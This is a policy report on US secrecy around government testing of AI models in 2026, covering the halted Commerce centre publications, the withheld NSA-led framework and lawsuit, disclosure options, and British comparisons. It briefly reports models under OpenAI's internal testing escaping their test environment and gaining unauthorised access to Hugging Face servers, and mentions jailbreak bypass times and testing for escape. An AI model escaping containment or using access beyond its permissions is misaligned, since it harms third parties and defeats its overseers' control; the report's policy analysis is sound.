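The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions, as long as an agency is still using them, and weakest for the fact that a test took place. Rivals may learn from that fact that a launch is near, but this stops mattering on launch day, and Altman readily confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. The main disputes of 2026 were about results and rules.

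### The halt on public evaluations

The Commerce centre used to publish some of its work. It released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on September 30, 2025, and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026. On June 9, 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that the White House had reined in the centre.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources. According to that story, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's order of June 2. They acted amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought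 the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, so rivalry between offices may have played a part as well as fear of misuse. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction when she told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that capable models raise national security problems. But he asked the White House to let the centre continue its work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". His argument was mainly about competition with China. American developers and researchers build on published evaluations, and the DeepSeek reports had warned businesses about security weaknesses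 in Chinese models. Budd also read the June order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers. If he is right, a company might not see the government's findings about its own model.

Budd wrote his letter on June 26, and his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), followed four days later. The reports did not resume. On November 8, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described a tiny office that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. The supposed reason for the pause was that agencies were still carrying out the order, but they had finished the framework by August 1. Because the pause continued for three more months, it looks more like a policy.

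In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent testing. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported that they also wanted agencies to test more rigorously for security threats and for models that escape closed test environments. Adopting their proposals would make secrecy more important, because the government would have more test results to publish or withhold.

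### The unpublished framework

The administration's explanation for withholding the August framework has changed. At first, officials simply chose not to release it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on August 4 that only participating companies would get the details, and noted that the June order doesn't require publication. An unnamed official told reporters that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished when CBS News checked on September 10.

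By then the administration was facing a lawsuit. On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It filed the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, subject to exemptions. Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The group sued on September 1. Its lawyers specified in the *Complaint* (2026) that they didn't want the classified tests or thresholds.

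The White House science office soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the office had redacted nearly everything except the names of two officials. The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

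The refusal came on October 30, in a letter from Cairncross's office. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the office had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and was withholding every page. An index attached to the letter describes the records:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31. The office cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and the protection of internal government advice.
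- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24, includes discussion of legal authorities. The office withheld it as internal advice.
- The other 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, tell AI companies which trusted partners the government has cleared for early access to a model. The office said the names came from confidential customer lists.

The national security exemption is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, because the exemption applies only to properly classified information. The official may have been wrong, somebody may have classified the document later, or only some passages may be classified. In the last case, the government would normally have to release the rest, but the office said it could not reasonably separate anything out. The exemption for internal advice also fits badly, because it mainly protects drafts and deliberations, while this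 is a finished document that officials have discussed with companies. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by November 6.

The index is still informative. The first message about trusted partners is dated a day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, so the government was apparently clearing partners five weeks before the framework existed. The reference to customer lists also suggests that companies propose partners and the White House approves them. These details are useful to a competitor or a member of Congress, but it is hard to see how they would help a foreign spy.

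### Would publication help attackers?

The most serious argument for secrecy is that an evaluation can guide attackers. A report might show a criminal which chatbot writes the best attack software, or which wording gets past a chatbot's filters.

How much this helps a criminal depends on what the criminal could find out anyway. A gang that wanted the best of five commercial models could subscribe to all five for perhaps $100 and try the same task on each over a weekend. A published ranking would save the gang that weekend, which is a real but small benefit, and the companies' own announcements already provide much of it. Anyone can read OpenAI's scores for Astra, for example. Britain's institute also published its verdict on Mythos, so the public can learn such findings even if American agencies withhold theirs.

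A working method for defeating a safeguard is much more dangerous, because it saves the gang skilled work and every other gang can copy it. But a report can leave the method out. GAO withheld its prompts and still told the public that all four chatbots had failed. Computer scientists did something similar in a paper published in June 2026 on a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another. Their prototype spread across an isolated test network with no human help. They removed some details of how they built it so that hackers couldn't use the paper to build their own, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing June 3 2026* (2026).

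Results for an unreleased model need more protection. If the government announced that a company's secret model could break into hardened browsers, foreign intelligence services would know which company to hack. That is a good reason to delay publication, but only until the company sells the model or abandons it.

### Would the tests still work?

Contamination, the problem OpenAI had with ExploitBench, is a sound reason to keep test questions secret. It doesn't justify withholding scores, because publishing that a model completed 32 of 50 tasks doesn't reveal the tasks.

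An agency can safely publish some of its tasks. Suppose it has 300 and releases 30 chosen at random. Outsiders can then see what kind of ability the test measures and point out badly designed tasks. If a later model completes 28 of the 30 public tasks (93 per cent) but only 60 of the 270 secret ones (22 per cent), the gap strongly suggests that the model learned the public answers, because randomly chosen tasks shouldn't be much easier than the rest. The agency can no longer rely on the released tasks to measure ability, but it can use them to test for this kind of contamination.

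Whether to keep thresholds secret is harder to decide. A developer that knows completing 30 tasks triggers review could train its model to complete only 29, perhaps by removing knowledge of one type of flaw, and avoid review without making the model much safer. Keeping the exact number secret prevents this, and developers could still use the rough public screen that Tech Policy Press suggested to decide when to volunteer.

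### Would developers still cooperate?

The NSA and the Commerce centre depend on companies to hand over unreleased models, and a company may share less if it expects its failures to be made public. Axios reported that the framework was expected to include terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These terms matter more in a voluntary scheme than in a compulsory one because the company can withdraw.

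Companies will sometimes accept publicity after a serious incident, as OpenAI did in 2026. In July, models it was testing internally escaped their test environment and gained unauthorised access to servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two independent evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. On August 26 it published a 37-page technical report, and the two groups published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions. Protect Democracy cites the episode as proof that safety analysis needs prompt disclosure.

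It is good evidence that detailed publication is possible within about six weeks, but weaker evidence that companies would routinely agree to it. The incident had damaged another company, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret, and OpenAI chose the investigators. A company whose unreleased model has only performed badly in a government test has no victim to answer to, so it has strong reason not to disclose the result.

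A bigger gap in the argument is that neither cooperation with companies nor the protection of unreleased products justifies silence about DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so the centre can test them without the company's help and publish the results without breaking a confidence. It can also leave its test questions out of the reports. Yet the halt seems to have covered these evaluations too. Officials have in effect stopped reporting to the public on the models that the August framework leaves out.

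### What outsiders can't do

Researchers can't repeat a secret evaluation. Repetition matters because tests of the same model can give very different results, as ExploitBench and ExploitGym did for Astra. People noticed the difference only because both scores were public. If the NSA had used one of the two tests in secret, its director might not have known that the other gave less than half the score.

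Outsiders also catch mistakes that insiders have stopped noticing, as the National Research Council's committee did with DHS's vulnerability index. With AI, the mistake is more likely to be an omission. Protect Democracy points out that, under the present rules, the evaluators who studied the Hugging Face attack can't tell whether the government's review tests for that kind of behaviour. If it doesn't, they are the people best qualified to point out the omission.

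Secrecy also hurts customers. A hospital choosing between, say, a free Chinese model and an American one that costs $200,000 a year would get little help from the developers' own reports, because each company picks the tests that suit it. A government report comparing the two on the same tests would be very useful to the hospital, and equally useful to ten thousand other buyers at no extra cost. Budd made the same point about businesses that want to avoid unsafe platforms. This benefit to buyers is the strongest practical reason to restart the centre's reports, since no individual hospital could afford to run the tests itself.

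State governments lose a shared baseline in much the same way. *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Becker, 2026) describes the problem in the California legislature. In August, members were considering SB 813, a bill to set up a commission and designate independent organisations to check AI systems against safety standards. Developers could choose whether to take part, as under the federal scheme. The bill could lead to standards on cybersecurity, which the federal framework apparently also covers. But no member was allowed to read the framework, so the legislature couldn't decide whether to copy it, add to it or depart from it.

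Becker supported the bill and wrote on behalf of the side that was suing, but the complaint is fair. California could pass a law that makes a company repeat a federal test under slightly different conditions, at some expense and with no gain in safety. It could also leave out a test because legislators wrongly assume the NSA already does it. Becker contrasted this secrecy with SB 813 itself, which consumer advocates could read in an early version. They objected to a liability provision and dropped their opposition after legislators removed it. To avoid duplication, legislators would need only the rules of the federal process and a general description of what it tests, which is also the least dangerous information to publish.

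### Room for political influence

A secret process makes it easier to favour friends. The complaint raises the possibility that some companies, or even some countries, get early access to powerful models through "undue influence" or "favoritism". Nolan reported that critics have similarly warned that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. There is no public evidence that officials have chosen trusted partners for political reasons, but even an honest official can't easily refute the suspicion while the 28 messages that would settle it are secret.

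The concern is greater because the Commerce centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Suppose the centre tests models from two companies, and one chief executive dines with the president while the other has just criticised him. If the centre publishes both sets of results, the critic's company can challenge a finding that looks unfair. If the results go only to the White House, that company may never learn why officials asked it to delay its launch.

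Publication can still be political. An administration could release every unflattering result for Chinese models and none for American ones, even if each report were accurate. The DeepSeek evaluations served American commercial interests, which Budd openly counted in their favour. A reader who saw only those reports would learn a lot about DeepSeek's faults but not whether American models shared them. The centre can protect against this by setting a rule in advance for which results it publishes and when.

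The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) and Protect Democracy, which agree on little else about regulation, both object to hidden criteria. An article that Protect Democracy (2026) submitted to the court warns that White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure" of AI governance. The risk is real because companies adapt to whatever process exists. A firm that has spent two years building good relations with the officials who approve partners will be reluctant to switch to published criteria.

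### Publishing later, or publishing less

Computer security has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a program could publish it at once, which warns users but also helps attackers, or keep quiet, which lets the program's maker ignore it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, sets a deadline for repairing the flaw, and then publishes the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, normally allows 90 days. If the maker misses the deadline, the team generally publishes anyway. In 2025 it began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which product is affected without describing the flaw.

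The method suits failed safeguards very well. If testers find wording that makes a chatbot help with a bomb, they can tell the company, wait while it fixes the weakness, and then report what happened. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. It also prevents disputes like the one that followed GAO's test, over whether months-old results still applied.

It suits dangerous abilities less well because there may be nothing to fix in the model itself. A model that can break into browsers keeps that ability for as long as it exists. The browsers have to be repaired instead, and some users will install the repairs late or never. The deadline for publishing such a result should therefore depend on when defenders have had a reasonable chance to act. Northgate's fictional model, Kestrel, went on sale on April 14. The government could publish its main findings 90 days later, on July 13, when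 trusted partners would have had four months to make repairs. Kestrel would still be in use, so the findings would still matter to customers.

Another option is to publish a summary and put the sensitive parts in a secret annex, as US agencies often do when they report to Congress. For Kestrel, the public part might read roughly: "In February, testers gave the model 50 attempts to take over fully updated computers, and it succeeded in 14 without human help. They spent two weeks on the work, used a version without safeguards, and didn't test its knowledge of biology." The annex would hold the tasks, the attack programs and the flaws. A hospital's computer staff could learn from the summary that they should install updates faster, while an attacker would learn little except that Kestrel is capable.

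The public can't compare a summary with the annex, though, so it has to trust whoever wrote the summary. Outside assessors with security clearances and the staff of congressional committees could make that comparison. Judges can do something similar in a dispute over public records by reading the withheld pages in private. A judge could read the framework's seven pages in fifteen minutes and decide which paragraphs need protection. Cleared reviewers can tell an agency that its test is faulty, but the California legislature and the hospital would still know nothing about it, so secret review has to come with a public summary.

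Coordinated disclosure is useful because its deadline applies automatically. The Commerce centre publishes nothing unless officials decide to release it, and they can always find a reason to wait another month. A better rule would require the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation 90 days after the model's release, whether the developer was American or Chinese, unless a named official gave a written reason for delay and set a new date. This exception would cover a flaw that power companies were still repairing, but it would not have covered five months of publishing nothing at all.

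## How the work is divided with the US standards centre

The Commerce Department's centre was testing unreleased AI models well before Trump's order of June 2026 put the NSA's director in charge of judging their hacking ability. The order left the centre open but did not specify how its tests should fit with the NSA's. The centre and the NSA therefore both examine how well new models can hack, and the centre, though smaller, is also supposed to cover biology, chemistry and foreign models.

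### Three names

Under Biden, the centre was the US AI Safety Institute. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described its purpose as understanding the risks of AI systems and advising on how to reduce them. In 2024 the institute drafted guidance for developers on managing misuse risk, and SIIA, a software trade association, commented on the draft that September in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024).

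On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's first change of name, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CIO Dive quoted Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

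The new mission nevertheless kept national security a high priority. Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), and to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. It also had to coordinate its tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists a further duty, to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This duty can conflict with testing, because a finding that an American model is dangerous gives foreign regulators a good reason to restrict it.

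Observers disagreed about how much the centre had changed along with its name. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought its core mission was the same, while Carvao (2025) thought its priorities had changed.

In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopting Trump's preferred term for AI. This time the mission hardly changed. The duties on the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely follow those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". In a small change, the page refers only to NIST staff as partners on voluntary standards, where the 2025 version, as SSTI reproduced it, named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The page still does not mention the NSA's classified test, which Trump had ordered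 months before the renaming.

### What the agreements with developers allow

The centre can't force a company to hand over a model, so it relies on agreements. On May 5, 2026, it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which makes Grok. It had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under Biden. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI plan.

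The agreements let government evaluators test a model before and after its public release. They also cover joint research. A company gets private warning of weaknesses that it can fix before launch, and the government learns about upcoming models and how American models compare with foreign ones.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The figure shows that companies do hand over their models. It is a poorer guide to how thoroughly the centre tests them, because an evaluation could be anything from an afternoon with a standard benchmark to a month's work by ten specialists. NIST didn't break the total down by subject or company.

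NIST says that developers "frequently" give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. If evaluators ask an ordinary chatbot 100 questions about nerve agents, and it refuses 95 and answers five correctly, they can't tell whether it knows the other 95 answers. If a version that doesn't refuse gets 70 of the 100 right, they learn that the model has a good deal of dangerous knowledge and that its safeguards blocked most of it. They need both facts because someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards. The word "frequently" implies that developers sometimes don't provide such versions, and in those cases a low score may reflect good refusals rather than a lack of ability.

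The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which are needed for secret subjects such as warhead design. The centre's mission, however, is to lead "unclassified evaluations", so it most likely arranges access to the model while agencies that hold the necessary secrets run the classified part.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

A measurement centre can't employ an expert on every weapon. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute therefore set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the founding members:

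- the defence department, including the NSA and the office responsible for the department's data and AI
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- DHS, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce. It covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

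Each member is supposed to lend expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. NIST doesn't specify who supplies what, but the agencies' ordinary work suggests a likely division. If Northgate, the fictional developer of Kestrel, gave the centre a version of its model without safeguards, NSA staff could write the hacking tasks, and CISA could explain which control systems power stations use. A physicist from Lawrence Livermore could mark the model's answers on nuclear weapons in a secure room, and a biologist from the National Institutes of Health could judge whether its instructions for growing a virus would work. The centre would combine the results, and Northgate would deal with one office instead of five.

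It is less clear what DHS can now contribute on chemical and biological weapons, because Congress has closed the department's office that handled them. CISA, the only part of DHS that NIST names as a member, specialises in computers and infrastructure.

NIST said in 2024 that the members would develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess national security risks together, and carry out red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. In May 2026 it added that the taskforce regularly gives the centre feedback and that evaluators from across the government may join its tests. Neither announcement identifies a benchmark or risk assessment that the taskforce has finished. Much of its output would be secret, so the lack of published results doesn't show that the members have been idle, but outsiders can't tell whether TRAINS does technical work together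 or only meets regularly.

The centre has produced at least one public document with two of the security agencies. In October 2026 it wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with CISA and the NSA's AI security centre. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI systems act without authorisation during training or testing, so it addresses loss of control rather than misuse.

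### Where the duties overlap

The centre's mission is broader than the classified process under Executive Order 14409, which covers only hacking. The table compares them.

| Subject | The Commerce centre | The classified process | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Leads unclassified evaluations | Measures models against a secret threshold, with the NSA's director deciding | Duplication |
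| Biology | Leads unclassified evaluations | Not covered | No threshold and no early access for defenders |
| Chemical weapons | Leads unclassified evaluations | Not covered | The same gap as in biology |
| Foreign models | Assesses their abilities, security flaws and hidden behaviour | No specific instruction, and the August framework leaves out open-weight models | Mostly left to the centre |

Having both the NSA and the centre test models for hacking could be useful, because their results can disagree. If the NSA found that Kestrel could break into almost anything and the centre found that it could barely write an exploit, somebody would have to find out why, and might discover a broken test. This works only if the two evaluators compare results, and it works less well if the centre gets its hacking tasks from the NSA through TRAINS, because both tests might then share the same mistake.

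The centre has no formal say when the two disagree. Trump gave the final decision to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to a civilian body, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out. NIST's director has no stated part in the decision, and the centre has no guaranteed chance to tell the NSA's director what it found, even if it has tested a model for months.

Developers may also be unsure which office to contact. The centre is officially industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, but Trump's order has developers "engage the Federal Government" without naming an office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says that the centre plays a role in the framework, so a company may have to hand over its model only once. Otherwise, Northgate could have to negotiate two sets of confidentiality terms, for two copies of Kestrel,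 in the month before launch.

The gap in biology is more serious. If the centre found that a model gave excellent advice on making a pathogen more contagious, it could warn the developer and other agencies. But unless the model was also good at hacking, the order's early-access scheme for trusted partners wouldn't apply. Early access might help here too, because companies that make DNA to order could use the model to look for dangerous sequences that their screening misses, much as browser makers look for flaws in their code. Trump could extend the scheme to biology without making it compulsory, though the government would need different partners and a different test.

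Neither remit explicitly includes nuclear weapons either. They are missing from the centre's list of demonstrable risks, though that list only gives examples, and from section 3 of Trump's order. The TRAINS taskforce does cover them, and the Energy Department's laboratories have the knowledge to do the testing. This arrangement is probably adequate as long as the laboratories keep taking part, but it depends on a taskforce the public knows little about.

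The centre's work on foreign models is hard to replace, because businesses learn nothing from the NSA's secret tests. The centre looks for backdoors (hidden ways of making a system misbehave) and other security problems that would matter to a business choosing a model. Some of this work has apparently continued despite the halt on the centre's public evaluations. The known example is an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after news of the halt. The centre's web page listed the assessment by late November.

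Some work overlaps even within NIST. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July on a programme that grades models on data reserved for the purpose. NIST attributes a new testing programme of this kind to its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not to the centre. The overlap seems harmless, since the division mainly offers researchers a place to test, but it gives developers one more government evaluator to keep track of.

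### DualChem, a test the centre helped to build

On October 28, 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with the centre. The two had announced their partnership in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

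The DualChem benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and carrying out syntheses. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, whereas older benchmarks mostly consist of openly harmful requests. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein. The same process might help make a useful substance or a dangerous one.

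Scale tested about 30 leading models on the 600 questions. They typically answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. On a test of that size, a gap of 17 percentage points is much too large to be luck.

Models often disagreed with the experts about how serious a question was, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a chatbot that refused every question with a possible bad use would be worthless to a chemistry student. But a sensible chatbot should refuse more often when the risk is high and the benefit low, and Scale didn't find that pattern. A developer could use this finding to improve a model without making it refuse more questions overall.

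DualChem doesn't fully measure uplift, although Sehwag said the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain from using a language model. Measuring that gain would require a comparison group without AI, like the one in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

The centre is also working on that problem. On November 24 it asked for public comments by February 22, 2027, on draft guidance about measuring uplift, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Earlier in 2026 it asked for comments on a draft about running automated benchmarks, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Publishing methods is traditional work for a standards body and gives little help to an attacker, which may be why this work has continued.

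Scale keeps DualChem's questions private to avoid contamination. Outsiders can still see the headline results and what kind of ability the benchmark measures, which is more than they can learn about the NSA's test. One weakness of the arrangement is that Scale builds tests for governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in building more. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. Fenkell also said that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He is right, but the government needs enough staff of its own to judge whether a contractor's test is any good.

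### The centre in November 2026

The centre lacks staff and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. If an experienced specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may have its own reasons, such as preferring a civilian tester it knows to an intelligence agency, but the request is still sensible.

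The centre also has no permanent director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the acting director has been the head of NIST, an agency whose work ranges from building safety to atomic clocks.

The centre's relationship with the White House has been changing since about the same time. Reuters, relaying a report in The Information, said on October 12 that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions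 about AI. In November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, described a looser arrangement in which the centre's officials had been "asked to informally report" to a White House office.

Critics who see a threat to the centre's independence told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials might change or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. The critics' case is stronger because Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. An evaluator who reports to him, even informally, may hesitate to write that a favoured company's model is unsafe. Informal reporting makes this worse because it leaves no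 clear record of who asked for a change.

Others think the centre could gain influence. This is plausible because Kratsios and Cairncross advise the NSA's director on which models to designate, and NIST's director does not. If the centre's specialists work for those two men, they can explain what a test score means or point out a badly designed benchmark before the decision is made. A report that sits in the Commerce Department until the following week would arrive too late.

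Publication has already been halted, and the centre may yet gain influence. The administration could get most of the benefit at less risk by lending a few specialists to the White House as advisers while the centre's director kept the final word on its findings. That would require a director with the time to do it. Supporters of the move also hope it will bring more money, but Congress sets the centre's budget, so better access to the president would help only if Trump asked for an increase and Congress agreed.

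## How Britain, France and other countries divide the work

Britain has also brought its AI testers closer to the head of government. In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute works with the Home Office and part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, and it still regularly publishes its findings. Britain's example suggests that governments can involve security agencies without halting publication as Washington did in June.

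The table compares five governments. The American row covers only testing before release.

| | Who is in charge | Who runs the tests | What the public sees | Police and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Cabinet Office | The AI Security Institute | Regular results, some for named models | Share expertise and research |
| France | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Four existing public bodies | Results of joint international tests | The national cybersecurity agency is a member |
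| European Union | European Commission | Its AI Office, which can hire experts | Rules and guidance so far | No part in supervising general-purpose models |
| China | The internet regulator, with other ministries | Mainly companies or assessors they hire, with official checks | Names of registered services | The police ministry helped write the rules |
| United States | NSA and Commerce Department | NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Very little since June 2026 | The NSA's director decides which models are covered |

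### Britain's AI Security Institute

The institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On February 14, 2025, the UK Government renamed it the AI Security Institute and made national security and protection from crime "founding principles" of its approach to AI. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to Parliament, the government said it would concentrate on the most serious risks and test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The American framework of August 2026, by contrast, leaves out open models.

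The government also set up a criminal misuse team, which the institute runs jointly with the Home Office. That ministry is responsible for policing, counterterrorism and the domestic intelligence service MI5, so it is the closest British counterpart to DHS. A February 2025 statement to the UK Parliament listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's subjects. Fraud and child sexual abuse are common, and police have thousands of cases to study. The Home Office can therefore estimate how often people attempt these crimes, while the institute works out what a model adds. DHS could not make such an estimate for biological terrorism.

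The same statement listed the institute's other partners as the defence ministry's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the "national security community" and the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre is part of GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, and advises the public and companies on computer security. For hacking, British intelligence staff advise a specialist testing body, which is almost the reverse of the American arrangement, where the NSA's director makes the decision and NIST advises.

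The institute has "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by the minister for AI. Its budget is about eight times that of the American centre. Narayan compares the institute with Britain's first factory inspectors, four men whom the government appointed in 1833 to cover thousands of mills. The inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent. The institute has no such power and depends on developers to give it unreleased models.

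That dependence makes it awkward for the institute to become part of a stricter system. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. A company that shares a model for research may be less forthcoming if the same testers could later help to fine it. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the government plans to change legislation and introduce a new way of responding to AI incidents. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

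The move to the Cabinet Office also creates a potential conflict of interest. The institute's new parent department leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, so it could become a customer of the companies whose models the institute tests. If the Cabinet Office wanted to buy a chatbot for 400,000 officials and the institute found that its safeguards failed easily, the finding would help the department decide whether to buy it. But a minister who had already announced the purchase might want the finding played down.

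Jade Leung now works on both sides of this arrangement. In September, Burnham made Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to his new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung can take a worrying result straight to the prime minister's advisers. But the taskforce's job also includes "unlocking" AI's economic opportunities, so Leung may have to give its members advice they don't want.

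### What Britain publishes

The AI Security Institute's work on open-weight models shows why publication is useful. In its tests of hacking ability, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Defenders can plan with these figures. If Kestrel, the fictional model from Northgate, went on sale on April 14, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability might appear between mid-August and mid-November. A gang could then run that model on its own computers even if Northgate suspended every suspicious account. The gap is an average over tests, and a model that does well on tests may do less well against a real company's network. Even so, an estimate of roughly four months would help a power company schedule its repairs.

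The results are as useful to American hospitals as to British ones, which weakens the American case for keeping quiet about Chinese models.

The institute also publishes research that has little to do with weapons. Its study of how chatbots change people's political opinions, which appeared in *Science*, involved 19 models and almost 77,000 people. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Persuasion matters to counterterrorism, but it is a much broader political concern.

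The institute discloses less about safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about ten minutes to find a general method of getting past the older model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for the newer model. The comparison shows that developers can make such attacks much harder. The report doesn't describe the methods or name the models, so buyers can't use it to choose between products.

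The AI Security Institute has also published material that might embarrass it or its ministers. In October 2026 it described one of its own tests, from July, in which a model attacked a real software project. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), from the institute's two directors, is dated November 29, and the institute announced it on its website the next day. American officials, by contrast, have withheld even their finished rules for developers.

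### AI and British terrorism law

Britain has another source of public information in this field that the United States lacks. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer from outside government, can see secret material and question officials, and reports to Parliament. Jonathan Hall held the post from 2019 until November 2026. In a long section on AI in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), he sorts the possible harms into seven kinds, from faster propaganda to new methods of attack, and considers whether existing law covers each.

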